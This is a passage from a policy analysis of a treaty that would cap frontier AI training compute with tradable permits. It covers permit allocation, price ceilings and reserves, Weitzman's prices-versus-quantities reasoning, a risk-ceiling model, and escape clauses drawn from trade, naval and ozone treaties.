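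Without trade, no division of the 60 permits would be acceptable to both governments. A could give up at most 18.3 units before its cost exceeded $5 billion, and B could give up at most 20 before its cost exceeded $2 billion. That totals 38.3 units, less than the 40 the treaty requires. Trade makes the agreement possible because it lowers the combined cost below the $7 billion that the two governments together think safety is worth. With the 45-unit limit on A's holdings, the combined cost would be $6.5 billion, which is still below that amount.

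Permits may be easier to give than cash. Few legislatures would vote to send a rival $0.9 billion a year, but more might accept a treaty whose national permit shares favoured that rival. The transfer also ends if the recipient leaves the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how allocating permits can go wrong. It capped Russia's and Ukraine's emissions at their 1990 levels, from before the Soviet economy collapsed, so both had far more permits than they needed. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not enter into force without Russia. The chance to sell surplus permits was one reason for Russia to ratify, and European support for its joining the World Trade Organization was another. But a buyer could use the surplus to emit more without anyone else emitting less. Some buyers insisted that the sellers spend the money on environmental projects. In 2012 the European Union,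 Japan and several other parties declared that they would not buy surplus permits left over from the protocol's first period.

The mistake was to fund the payment by adding permits to the total. Suppose a third state, C, would use 2 units of training a year. If the negotiators add 10 permits to the budget to bring C in, it can sell 8 of them to A and B, who can then train 8 units more than the original cap of 60 allowed. If the 10 permits come from A's and B's shares instead, C receives the same payment and total training stays at 60. This is harder to negotiate because A and B can see what they are giving up.

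States without frontier developers may want something other than permits. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining, including in a proposed agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip access and permits work well together, since a permit is useless without chips unless its holder can sell it. Christoph suggests a third incentive, spending the revenue from permit auctions on audit capacity and safety research in countries that lack them. A tenth of the $18 billion in the example would provide $1.8 billion a year for this, and no permits would have to be transferred between countries.

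### Three proposals for permit systems

Three proposals from 2026 would use tradable permits for AI, but each caps something different.

| | Bornstein and Bedi | Christoph | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Power used for inference | Compute for high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Production of chips and robots |
| First allocation | Free, by benchmark | Auctions | Sale to the highest bidder |
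| Main purpose | Lower emissions, more competition | Incentives for safety | Slower and more widely shared growth |

Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficiency by letting small companies sell spare permits to wasteful larger ones. They exclude training because they fear that capping all AI computation would harm research. They designed the system for domestic use under a single governing body. It gives permits away so that companies don't move to countries without a cap, a risk they call "AI leakage".

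They support it with a model in which a company's results improve with the computation x it uses, while each FLOP costs a. The company's loss from imperfect results is 1/x^k, where k measures how quickly more computation reduces that loss. Without permits, the company chooses

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If a developer must also surrender a permit worth b for every FLOP, its cost per FLOP in this formula rises from a to a + b, so it uses less compute. If k is 1 and the permit price b equals the computing cost a, its compute use falls by 29 percent.

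The proof treats the company's allocation as fixed, but under the proposed benchmark it depends on the company's recent output, measured in FLOP. A company that computes more this year therefore receives more permits later, which weakens its reason to cut back. The cap also covers only inference, which is the bigger problem for a treaty. Since developers can use many of the same chips for training, making inference more expensive would give them a reason to do more training.

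Bornstein and Bedi discuss two objections, that regulation slows growth and innovation and that a country may need the most powerful AI for its security. They answer that the rules should be light enough for small firms to bear and should preserve national AI interests. That may satisfy a domestic legislature, but it doesn't settle how rival states would share a cap. They credit American export controls with pushing the Chinese company DeepSeek, their main example of forced efficiency, to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. Under a treaty, scarce training permits might have the same effect, and the cap would then have to fall faster.

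Christoph's proposal, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, comes closest to the permits in the running example. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a multiplier based on its safeguards and the potential for misuse. If a careful developer had a multiplier of 0.8 (an invented figure), a 5-unit run would use 4 permits. A careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 7.5 permits for the same run.

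With the weights, the cap no longer fixes the amount of training. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 60 permits would cover 75 units. That could be worthwhile if the safeguards worked, but inspectors have no reliable way to judge them. Christoph replies that bank regulators face the same difficulty when they require more capital for riskier loans, and that an imperfect adjustment for risk is better than none. But after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators no longer trusted risk weights alone, so they added a limit on bank borrowing that ignores them. A compute treaty could similarly keep an unweighted budget of 60 units and use the multipliers only to decide how quickly each developer used up its share.

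Christoph also concedes that developers might split their work into runs below the threshold, and that monitoring could become a tool of government surveillance. He would rely on random audits and escalating penalties instead of watching every run. If permits cost $300 million and the chance of detection were one in five, the penalty for an uncovered unit would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A regulator can collect that from a domestic company, but not from a foreign government that hides a run.

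**Plan A**, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the only one of the three built around a deal between the United States and China. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan, under which countries would restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, cap their total production of robots and compute, and sell permits "to the highest bidder". Companies could then trade the permits freely, and citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. They add that it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies must pay before building anything.

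These permits would limit how fast compute grows but would not reduce it. The scenario lets production grow fourfold a year and sets an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032, compared with about 20 million frontier chips worldwide today. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan, describe the cap as one doubling of growth a year. Other parts of the plan, including a pause in AI capabilities, serve the purpose that a training cap serves in the running example.

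Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more hardware than before. In the interview, Kokotajlo accepts the danger and proposes that, if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it was made. That would work only if both sides were willing to do it. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project announcement, a commenter who worked on the scenario prefers a version that severely limits the supply of compute, which he thinks could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years even if research on algorithms continued.

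A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. When Washington and Beijing disagree in the scenario, their presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. Kokotajlo replied that improvising case by case would still be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure. His answer is reasonable for a rare dispute over one dangerous line of research, but it works less well for permits, because someone has to set the caps every year and decide whether each cross-border sale is valid. Buyers also won't pay much for a permit that could be cancelled in the next dispute between presidents.

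## Setting a price ceiling on permits

In the running example, the budget is 60 units and permits cost $300 million each in an ordinary year. If developers A and B want more training and the budget stays the same, only the price rises. Suppose the regulator sets a price ceiling of $450 million. If the price reaches the ceiling, the regulator sells extra permits at that price, so the amount of training increases and the price stops rising.

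### A year when demand jumps

Suppose a new training method makes compute more valuable, so that without a treaty A would now use 80 units and B 60. These figures are invented, and the slopes of the two cost curves stay the same. Under the budget of 60, the developers together have to give up 80 units instead of 40. Their combined marginal cost rises by $7.5 million with each unit given up, so the permit price doubles to 80 × $7.5 million = $600 million. B's first unit of training is worth exactly that much, so B sells all its permits and stops training.

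With the ceiling in force, no developer gives up a unit worth more than $450 million. Together they give up $450 million ÷ $7.5 million = 60 units and train with the other 80. The regulator sells 20 extra permits for a total of $9 billion, and total training is a third above the budget.

A regulator can also limit how many extra permits it sells. Murray, Newell and Pizer call this limited stock an allowance reserve. If the reserve holds 10 units, developers buy all of them and still have to give up 70, so the price settles at $525 million. The reserve caps training at 70 units, but the price can still rise above $450 million. Anyone who bought a reserve permit for $450 million could immediately resell it for $525 million, so the regulator would do better to auction the permits with a minimum bid of $450 million.

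| Invented figures, per year | Budget only | Unlimited sales at $450 million | Reserve of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit price | $600 million | $450 million | $525 million |
| Total training | 60 units | 80 units | 70 units |
| A's training | 60 units | 65 units | 62.5 units |
| B's training | 0 | 15 units | 7.5 units |
| Combined cost of restraint | $24 billion | $13.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
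| Paid to the regulator | 0 | $9 billion | $5.25 billion |

The limit of 5 units per run applies whatever permits cost, and the regulator can't sell exemptions from it. Unlimited permit sales therefore raise the number of full-sized runs from 12 to 16 without allowing a larger one. The limit doesn't restrict small experiments, and the 20 extra units would cover 2,000 of them at 10^24 FLOP each, the most the MIRI draft allows per run.

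A ceiling can also make a ban on permit sales between rivals ineffective. Suppose country A holds 36 permits, country B holds 24, and neither may sell abroad. A would buy 29 permits from the regulator and train with 65 units, just as it would with free trade, while B used all 24 of its own. Total training would reach 89 units. If the treaty instead allowed trade but limited A to 45 permits, including any from the regulator, A would buy 9 from B and the regulator would sell none. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* makes a related theoretical point, that fixed allocations can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. That condition applies here because, to B's government, a unit of training in A is a poor substitute for one at home.

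If the ceiling never rises, growing demand gradually turns the cap into a tax. Once A and B wanted 200 units a year, a price of $450 million per permit would hold them only to 140, and the regulator would be selling 80 permits on top of the original 60. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed ceiling, because they lower the permit cost of a given capability. If they triple what each unit of compute achieves every year, the ceiling has to triple annually to keep that cost constant, reaching $1.35 billion after one year and about $4 billion after two.

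Developers who can save permits have a further reason to buy them. If A expects a price of $1 billion next year, it will buy as many as it can now at $450 million. Unlimited sales would let it save enough permits to exceed next year's budget, whereas a reserve limits the excess to 10 units. Murray and colleagues criticise several earlier studies of carbon prices for neglecting how firms save and borrow permits as new information arrives.

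Carbon markets in the United States use both limited reserves of permits and unlimited sales at a ceiling price. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers power plants in northeastern states, keeps a reserve. In March 2024 buyers took that year's entire reserve in the first quarterly auction, at a price just above the $15.92 trigger. By September the price had risen to $25.75. California has two limited reserves and, above them, unlimited sales at a ceiling that started at $65 a tonne in 2021. Up to the end of 2024 the market price hadn't reached the trigger for even the lower reserve, so the ceiling had never been used.

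California must use the money from any permits it sells at the ceiling price to cut emissions elsewhere by at least as many tonnes as those permits allow. A compute regulator couldn't do the same if the treaty covered all large training, because there would be nobody outside the cap whom it could pay to train less. It could subtract the extra units from later budgets, but the models trained with them would already exist. Christoph's permit proposal includes no price ceiling.

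### Whether to fix a price or an amount

Once demand is high enough, a price ceiling with unlimited permit sales works as a price rule, whereas a plain budget is a quantity rule. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each does better. A regulator that knew every cost could get the same result from either rule, because it could set the price that produces the quantity it wants. The results differ when the regulator has to commit to a price or quantity before it knows what restraint will cost.

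Let c be the amount by which the marginal cost of restraint rises with each unit developers give up, and b the amount by which marginal harm rises with each extra unit of training. The regulator aims for the point where it expects marginal cost to equal marginal harm, which in the example is 60 units and $300 million. Marginal cost then turns out to be α higher than expected, where α can be negative and averages zero over many years, with variance σ².

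Each extra unit of training lowers the marginal cost of restraint by c and raises marginal harm by b, so the ideal response is to allow α/(b + c) more units. A fixed budget allows none. A fixed price lets developers add α/c units, which is too many, because developers ignore the rising harm. An error of e units causes a loss of ½(b + c)e², the area of the triangle between the two lines. Subtracting the price rule's loss from the budget's and averaging over α gives

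advantage of the price rule = σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

A price therefore does better than a budget when marginal harm rises less steeply than marginal cost, and worse when marginal harm rises more steeply. In the example, c is $7.5 million. Suppose demand without a treaty is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units, which makes α either −$150 million or +$150 million. At a fixed price of $300 million, developers would train with 40 or 80 units.

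| Rise in marginal harm per extra unit (invented) | Harm from the 80th unit | Better rule | Average advantage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | $350 million | Price | $1 billion |
| $7.5 million | $450 million | Neither | 0 |
| $12.5 million | $550 million | Budget | $1 billion |

Negotiators who can't estimate the slope of harm could ask whether the 80th unit of training would do more than $450 million of harm, given that the 60th does $300 million. They would also have to be fairly sure of the cost slope, because a pricing error lets through more training when the cost curve is flatter. In the example, a ceiling that is $75 million too low releases 10 more units. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the cost slope favours the budget, and for AI that uncertainty is large because nobody has measured well how far research can replace compute.

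The basic formula also assumes that whatever raises the cost of restraint has no effect on harm, which is probably wrong for AI. A method that makes a unit of training more valuable to a developer probably produces a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous. Weitzman covers this case in a footnote and finds that it favours the budget. If every $2 rise in the value of a unit came with a $1 rise in its harm, the price rule's $1 billion advantage in the table's top row would become a $0.5 billion disadvantage. If harm rose by more than $1 for every $2, the price rule would do worse than the budget however flat the harm curve was. This is a strong argument against unlimited sales in the demand shock above, because a new training method caused it.

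With many independent producers, a single price shifts work to whoever can do it most cheaply, which separate quotas can't do. This advantage of price rules in Weitzman's paper hardly applies here because tradable permits already do this without giving up the cap.

### Combining a budget with a price

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) suggested combining permits with charges. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) explains that such a hybrid includes pure permits and pure charges as special cases. If the price of extra permits is very high, nobody buys them and the budget acts as a fixed cap. If the regulator issues very few permits, developers always need extra ones and the price works as a tax. A well-chosen hybrid therefore can't do worse than either rule alone.

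Pizer simulated a carbon tax, a permit system and a hybrid of the two for climate change. The best tax produced a gain of $337 billion and the best permit system only $69 billion, while the best hybrid did only slightly better than the tax. The hybrid was nearly a tax itself, because for 2010 it issued permits for 5 billion tonnes of carbon, well below actual emissions in 1990, and sold additional permits at $7 a tonne.

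The hybrid was more useful when the target was wrong. Holding 2010 emissions to the 1990 level would have caused a net loss of more than $10 billion that year, because some of the simulated economies grew quickly and needed very expensive cuts. The hybrids Pizer compared, with trigger prices of up to $25 a tonne, lost around $2 billion at worst. A negotiator might reasonably want the same protection against setting a compute budget too low.

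But this result depends on every tonne of carbon emitted in a year doing almost equal harm. That was true in 1995 because the year's emissions equalled only about 6 percent of the carbon that industry had added to the atmosphere. In Pizer's estimates for 2010, the marginal cost of cutting emissions rose thousands of times more steeply than the marginal harm from them. Training compute accumulates faster. If its use triples every year, the latest year accounts for two-thirds of all the compute ever used for training.

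A treaty could also set a minimum price, so that the cap tightened when limiting training cost little. Suppose demand without a treaty fell to 70 units. Under the 60-unit budget, permits would cost $75 million each. If the regulator auctioned the permits with a minimum price of $150 million, developers would buy only 50. The 10 unsold permits would partly offset the extra training that the price ceiling allows in years when permits are expensive.

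### Danger that begins at an unknown point

Weitzman's formula treats harm as a smooth curve, but some kinds of harm start abruptly. His examples include the point at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. Near such a point, a small error in the amount can do great harm, so the regulator should fix the amount. If negotiators knew that catastrophe began just above 70 units of training a year, the budget of 60 would be safe and a reserve of 10 would use up the whole margin. Unlimited sales at $450 million would take training past the threshold.

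*Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) argues that the case for a budget is weaker than it looks. Pizer used a model with more than a thousand possible futures and varied how suddenly damage rose beyond three degrees of warming. In the main catastrophic case, damage was negligible below three degrees and destroyed the economy above four. The best emissions limit gained more than $600 billion over the best carbon tax, but both gained over $34 trillion compared with doing nothing. The limit was never more than 10 percent better than the tax, even with the most sudden damage Pizer tried.

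The difference was small partly because almost any policy that prevents a catastrophe has very large benefits. Another reason is that regulators control emissions rather than temperature, and they don't know exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, so they have to set a low limit or a high tax to be safe. A compute budget has the same weakness, since FLOP only loosely determine what a model can do.

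However, these carbon taxes were far higher than anyone would choose to relieve costs. With ordinary damage, the best tax rose from about $8 a tonne in 2010 to $30 in 2060, while with catastrophic damage it started at $35 and passed $500. The higher tax prevented disaster by making restraint worthwhile in nearly every possible future. A price ceiling has the opposite purpose of limiting how much restraint a developer has to accept.

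Pizer's simulations also assumed that the regulator knew where the threshold was. If its location is uncertain enough, expected harm rises gradually even though the actual harm would be sudden. Suppose a catastrophe costing $9 trillion begins at some level of annual training, and this level is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range above 60 units. Each extra unit within the range adds the same probability of catastrophe, so expected marginal harm is constant across the range, and a price is better than a quantity limit under Weitzman's formula.

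But the price has to cover the expected harm from the extra units. The 20 extra units in the demand shock bring in $9 billion, which is enough only if together they raise the chance of catastrophe by no more than 1 in 1,000. If each unit raised it by 1 percentage point, the price would have to be $90 billion a unit. Nobody would buy at that price, so the rule would amount to a ban on training above 60 units.

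No government can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. A limited reserve of permits is therefore safer than unlimited sales, because negotiators can cap the total in advance at the most they are willing to risk. If they already suspect that the danger starts just above the budget, they shouldn't have a reserve either.

### Fixing the risk and letting the date vary

A government could try to limit the danger directly instead of limiting compute or its price. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a maximum risk of catastrophe per month and a maximum delay in AI development. Gan compares the problem with Weitzman's because each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A ceiling on monthly risk leaves the length of development open, while a rule fixing how a developer divides its compute determines the dates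 but not the risk.

| Rule | What it fixes | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget | Total training | Permit price |
| Price ceiling with unlimited sales | Highest permit price | Total training |
| Risk ceiling | Highest monthly risk | Development dates |
| Fixed division of compute | Development dates | Risk |

In Gan's model, a developer divides a growing supply of compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The monthly risk is

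risk = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of operating the current model, v is the speed of progress, k is the danger per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k can change as models improve. A slower developer takes fewer steps per month but spends longer with each dangerous model, so delay reduces the total risk only if safety research makes good use of the time. How productive that research is, nobody knows.

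Gan takes most of the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes 18 months to advance from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The regulator wants to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month across three companies and to delay no stage of progress by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival can't catch up.

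Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to raise S by ln 57, or roughly 4.05. If all compute went to safety research, S would grow by at most 0.236 a month, and the work would take at least 4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. It could therefore meet both limits if safety research were at least 57 percent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes, but no rule could meet them if it were less productive than that.

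This test is generous because it leaves no compute for building the models, so Gan also looks for a workable plan. In this plan, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research while its compute quadruples. It then follows its original development path a year late, which takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spends the rest on safety research. The developer keeps both promises if the initial model is already below the risk ceiling and safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

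At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A developer that slowed down to obey the risk ceiling would finish 25 months behind its full-speed schedule if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it were a quarter as productive. A fixed division of compute would keep to the planned dates, but it can raise the chance of catastrophe. In one version, a developer cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of its compute. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would operate dangerous models for longer.

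These figures illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. Gan describes the inputs as judgments and notes that other forecasters put the danger far below 75 percent. Using a lower figure doesn't change the two productivity limits, because Gan lowers the risk ceiling in proportion. The plan depends much more on whether early safety research still protects later models. If half of the knowledge from that research became useless as models improved, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

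A monthly limit also lets a lot of risk accumulate. Thirty months at the ceiling would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, although the simulated plans carry much less risk because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. Assessors would have to measure the risk, which is harder than counting FLOP. A compute treaty might also undermine the plan, which relies on compute quadrupling during the year of waiting.

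Unlimited permit sales are hard to reconcile with a promise to limit risk. If demand jumped, developers could buy more permits at $450 million a unit and train more, even if safety research had fallen behind. A regulator could suspend sales whenever its assessors reported too much risk, but developers would then lose the certainty about costs that the ceiling was supposed to give them.

### Who sets the price and who keeps the money

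The parties are likely to disagree about the ceiling because it helps permit buyers and hurts sellers. Suppose A starts the year of high demand with 36 permits and B with 24. Without a ceiling, B sells all its permits for $14.4 billion, leaving it with a net cost of $3.6 billion. If unlimited extra permits are available at $450 million each, B sells only 9, for $4.05 billion, and its net cost rises to about $6.1 billion. A's net cost falls from $20.4 billion to $16.4 billion.

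The regulator has $9 billion to share out, and B needs at least $2.5 billion of it to be no worse off than before. An equal split would benefit both developers, not counting the harm from the extra training. The treaty should set the shares before anyone knows who will buy and who will sell.

Negotiators could also write the ceiling into the treaty as a formula, for instance one and a half times the expected market price, with a yearly increase to account for better algorithms. If a committee set it annually instead, A would argue for a low ceiling and B for a high one. Weitzman notes that an agency in charge of prices may be more flexible than a legislature in charge of quantities but also more likely to give in to special interests. A fixed ceiling at least discourages exaggeration, because developers can buy extra permits without having to convince a committee that restraint has become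 ruinous.

The states could agree on a price and let each government collect the money at home, which would avoid an argument over a shared fund. Foreign Policy In Focus' *After Kyoto* describes a similar climate agreement, in which countries would levy a common carbon tax and have no international emissions limits. It cites long experience with coordinated taxes in the European Union and coordinated tariffs in trade.

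A government could undermine the price ceiling by returning what its developers pay for permits. A fixed annual grant would do little harm, since a developer would receive it however much it trained, but a subsidy for each unit of training would encourage more training. If A's government paid its developer $200 million a unit, a permit at the ceiling would effectively cost the developer $250 million, and A would use almost 72 units instead of 65. With unlimited permit sales, this would increase total training by almost 7 units, whereas under a strict budget it would raise the permit price and leave the total at 60.

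A treaty could require governments to pay the proceeds from permit sales into an international fund. Extra training would then cost the country money, even if the government paid for its developer's permits. Inspectors would still have trouble finding subsidies, because governments can hide them in cheap electricity, military contracts or loans that nobody expects the developer to repay.

Some governments might willingly pay the full price. The $9 billion for all 20 extra units is less than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A state might consider that cheap if it believed the extra training would give it a lasting military lead. A price ceiling with unlimited permit sales would hardly restrain total training by such a state, so the treaty would have to rely on the per-run limit and a cap on chips.

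## Writing a temporary escape clause

Under a price ceiling with unlimited sales, a party can exceed the cap by paying, whereas an escape clause also requires a reason. Suppose country A wants to exceed the 5-unit per-run limit in the running example because C, a country outside the treaty, is preparing a 7-unit run. The treaty must specify whether that event qualifies, who confirms it, how much larger A's run may be, what A gives up in return, how long the permission lasts, and how A returns to the limit.

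### Why escape should cost something

Political scientists have worked out the logic of escape clauses mainly for trade. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. In each period, an unpredictable shock changes how hard companies at home press for protection. A government can keep its promise, break it, or use an escape clause, which means raising barriers openly, accepting a penalty and lowering them again in the next period. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself later. If a government breaks its promise without accepting the penalty, cooperation ends for good.

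Let g be what a government gains by exceeding its limit this year, k what it loses by using the clause, and K the largest loss it would accept to keep the agreement in force. If g is smaller than both k and K, the government complies. If g is larger than k, and k is no more than K, it uses the clause. If both g and k exceed K, it breaks the agreement.

In an invented example, a compute treaty is worth $5 billion a year to country B after its costs, and B values each year 80 percent as much as the year before. All future years together are then worth 5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = $20 billion, which is K. B would gain $3 billion by exceeding its limit in an ordinary year and $30 billion by doing so in a rare crisis.

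| Cost of using the clause (invented figures) | Ordinary year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| $10 billion | Complies | Uses the clause |
| $25 billion | Complies | Breaks the treaty |
| No clause | Complies | Breaks the treaty |

If escaping costs $1 billion, B escapes every year and the limit has no effect. At $25 billion, B would be paying more than the treaty is worth to it, so the clause would be useless in a crisis. Any cost between $3 billion and $20 billion works. B pays without being forced because it wants the treaty to survive, and the international body only has to confirm to the others that B has paid.

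Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to sign. The political scientist James Fearon had shown that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because they will be bound by them for longer. A clause that lets a state deviate occasionally gives states less reason to bargain hard.

K falls when a government cares less about the future. If B valued each year only 60 percent as much as the one before, K would drop to $7.5 billion, and a $10 billion charge would lead B to break the treaty in a crisis. A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years may well think this way, so the charge would have to be lowest when escape is most dangerous.

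### The evidence from trade agreements

The escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), let a government restrict imports that seriously injured one of its industries. Exporting countries could then demand compensation or retaliate. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They much preferred antidumping duties, which they used more than 2,000 times after 1970. These duties target foreign goods sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation. Governments also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales.

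Governments tried to reverse this in the 1995 WTO rules, which banned voluntary limits and suspended the right to retaliate against a safeguard (the trade-law term for this kind of escape) for its first three years. The change didn't help much. Between 1995 and 2006, governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations, about nine times the number of safeguard and anti-subsidy cases. Bown (2002) argued that safeguards would stay unpopular unless the WTO also reformed its rules on antidumping and on settling disputes. The same could happen under a compute treaty. If the drafters carefully set what a party must give up to use the escape clause but leave a loose exemption for safety research, developers will probably label other training as safety research.

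It is harder to establish whether flexibility makes states cooperate more. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) compared states that had a domestic antidumping system, and could therefore use the WTO's main form of flexibility, with states without one. States that join the WTO are also more likely to adopt such a system, so the system could be a result of joining rather than a cause, and a government keen on trade might do both anyway. To account for this, Kucik and Reinhardt modelled the two decisions together. They found that states with an antidumping system were still significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs, and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

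This is the best evidence for putting an escape clause in a compute treaty, but it has two weaknesses. A correction for selection is only as reliable as its assumptions about what drives each decision. The lower tariffs may also overstate the gain. *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (Kucik 2010) reports that critics think governments partly replace tariffs with less visible barriers. A state could similarly accept a strict compute limit and then do much of its training under exceptions, so a fair test of the treaty would have to count that training too.

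Kucik also studied who wants escape clauses, using 330 trade agreements signed since 1960. Companies that compete with imports benefit when their country uses the clause, while exporters suffer the retaliation. The balance between the two groups strongly predicted how flexible an agreement was. In a compute treaty, AI developers could do extra training, while companies that depend on imported chips might bear the retaliation. The wording of the clause could then reflect which group lobbied harder rather than how dangerous the training was.

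Escape clauses are less familiar in arms control than in trade. Rosendorff and Milner found no temporary escape clauses in the missile treaties they considered, and suggest that domestic pressure on such treaties is weaker because the military is the main interested party. A compute cap would restrict private companies with large revenues, so it would probably face domestic pressure closer to that on trade agreements.

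### Three older clauses

World trade law, the naval treaties of the 1930s and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer each show a different way to write the six parts of the clause.

| Part of the clause | WTO safeguards | London Naval Treaty of 1936 | Montreal Protocol, critical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Rising imports that seriously injure an industry | A non-party acquires a ship beyond the treaty's limits | Users have no feasible substitute, and a ban would disrupt their market |
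| Who confirms it | The importing state, subject to later challenge | Each party for itself, after consultation | All the parties, advised by experts |
| Extra amount | Enough to prevent or repair the injury | Whatever the party thinks its security requires | A stated tonnage for each use |
| Cost | Compensation or retaliation, often only after three years | The other parties may exceed the limits too | Applications and research into substitutes |
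| Length | Four years, or eight with an extension | The rest of the treaty's term | Usually one year |
| Return | Gradual relaxation, then a ban on reuse | None | The exemption lapses |

Under trade safeguard rules, the state that wants to escape decides first, and other states may challenge it afterwards. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against them in November 2003 and Washington withdrew them in December, but by then they had protected American steelmakers for about 20 months. A challenge that took this long would come far too late to stop a training run, because a data centre with 128,000 H100s could finish a 7-unit run in little more than four months.

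The ban on reuse is more promising. After a safeguard ends, the state normally can't impose another on the same product for as long as the last one applied. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) found that such a ban can leave the parties better off. A government knows more than its partners about the pressure it is under, so it can exaggerate that pressure. It is less likely to do so if using the clause today means going without it later.

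Safeguards are also rare because many states have easier options. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, counted products separately for each of 106 WTO members and found that governments had adopted safeguards for only 681 of about 416,000, or 0.16 percent. For 54 percent of the products, governments charged less than the maximum tariff they had promised, so they could raise the tariff without special permission. Another 22 percent had no maximum. A compute treaty could create similar headroom by giving states more permits than they need, but that would weaken the cap all the time rather than occasionally.

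**The London naval treaties** come closest to the situation of A and C. The 1930 treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Under Article 21, if a party thought an outsider's shipbuilding had materially affected its security, it could announce how much extra tonnage it needed and exceed its limit. The other parties could then make a proportionate increase in the same class of ship. Britain used this "escalator" clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

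The 1936 treaty between the United States, Britain and France limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In February 1938 the three parties asked Japan, which had walked out of the treaty negotiations, to confirm that it was not building anything larger. Japan refused to answer. The three parties had reports that it was building larger ships, but no proof. At the end of March they invoked the treaty's escalator clause, and after three months of consultation they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

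The parties were right about Japan, which had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, but they had badly underestimated the ship, which displaced about 64,000 tons. Consultation helped by producing a new common limit instead of leaving each party to set its own. Yet the limit never came back down, and the treaty lapsed in practice when war began in 1939. A three-month delay was reasonable for ships that took several years to build, but for a training run it could be most of the time available.

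**The Montreal Protocol** requires a state to get permission in advance. After rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most purposes in 1996, they could still apply to make them for *essential uses*, mainly asthma inhalers. An applicant had to show that health, safety or the functioning of society required the use, that no acceptable substitute existed, and that existing CFC stocks were not enough. An expert panel reviewed each application and the parties then decided. As companies developed inhalers without CFCs, governments stopped applying.

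*Critical uses* of methyl bromide, a pesticide, caused more trouble because the test for an exemption included economic disruption. For 2005, the first year of the ban in rich countries, the parties exempted around 9,500 tonnes for the United States, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. American strawberry growers had a strong lobby. The exemptions shrank as farmers found alternatives, and the last American one, for 2016, covered about 235 tonnes. In an emergency, the protocol also lets a party use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the secretariat, and experts review the decision later.

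### Four events that could justify extra training

Finke describes a trade-off in choosing conditions for relaxing a treaty, and it applies to any trigger. Conditions that anyone can check tend to measure risk poorly, while better measures are easier to dispute. For example, chips are easy to count, but a count doesn't measure how well their owner can use them.

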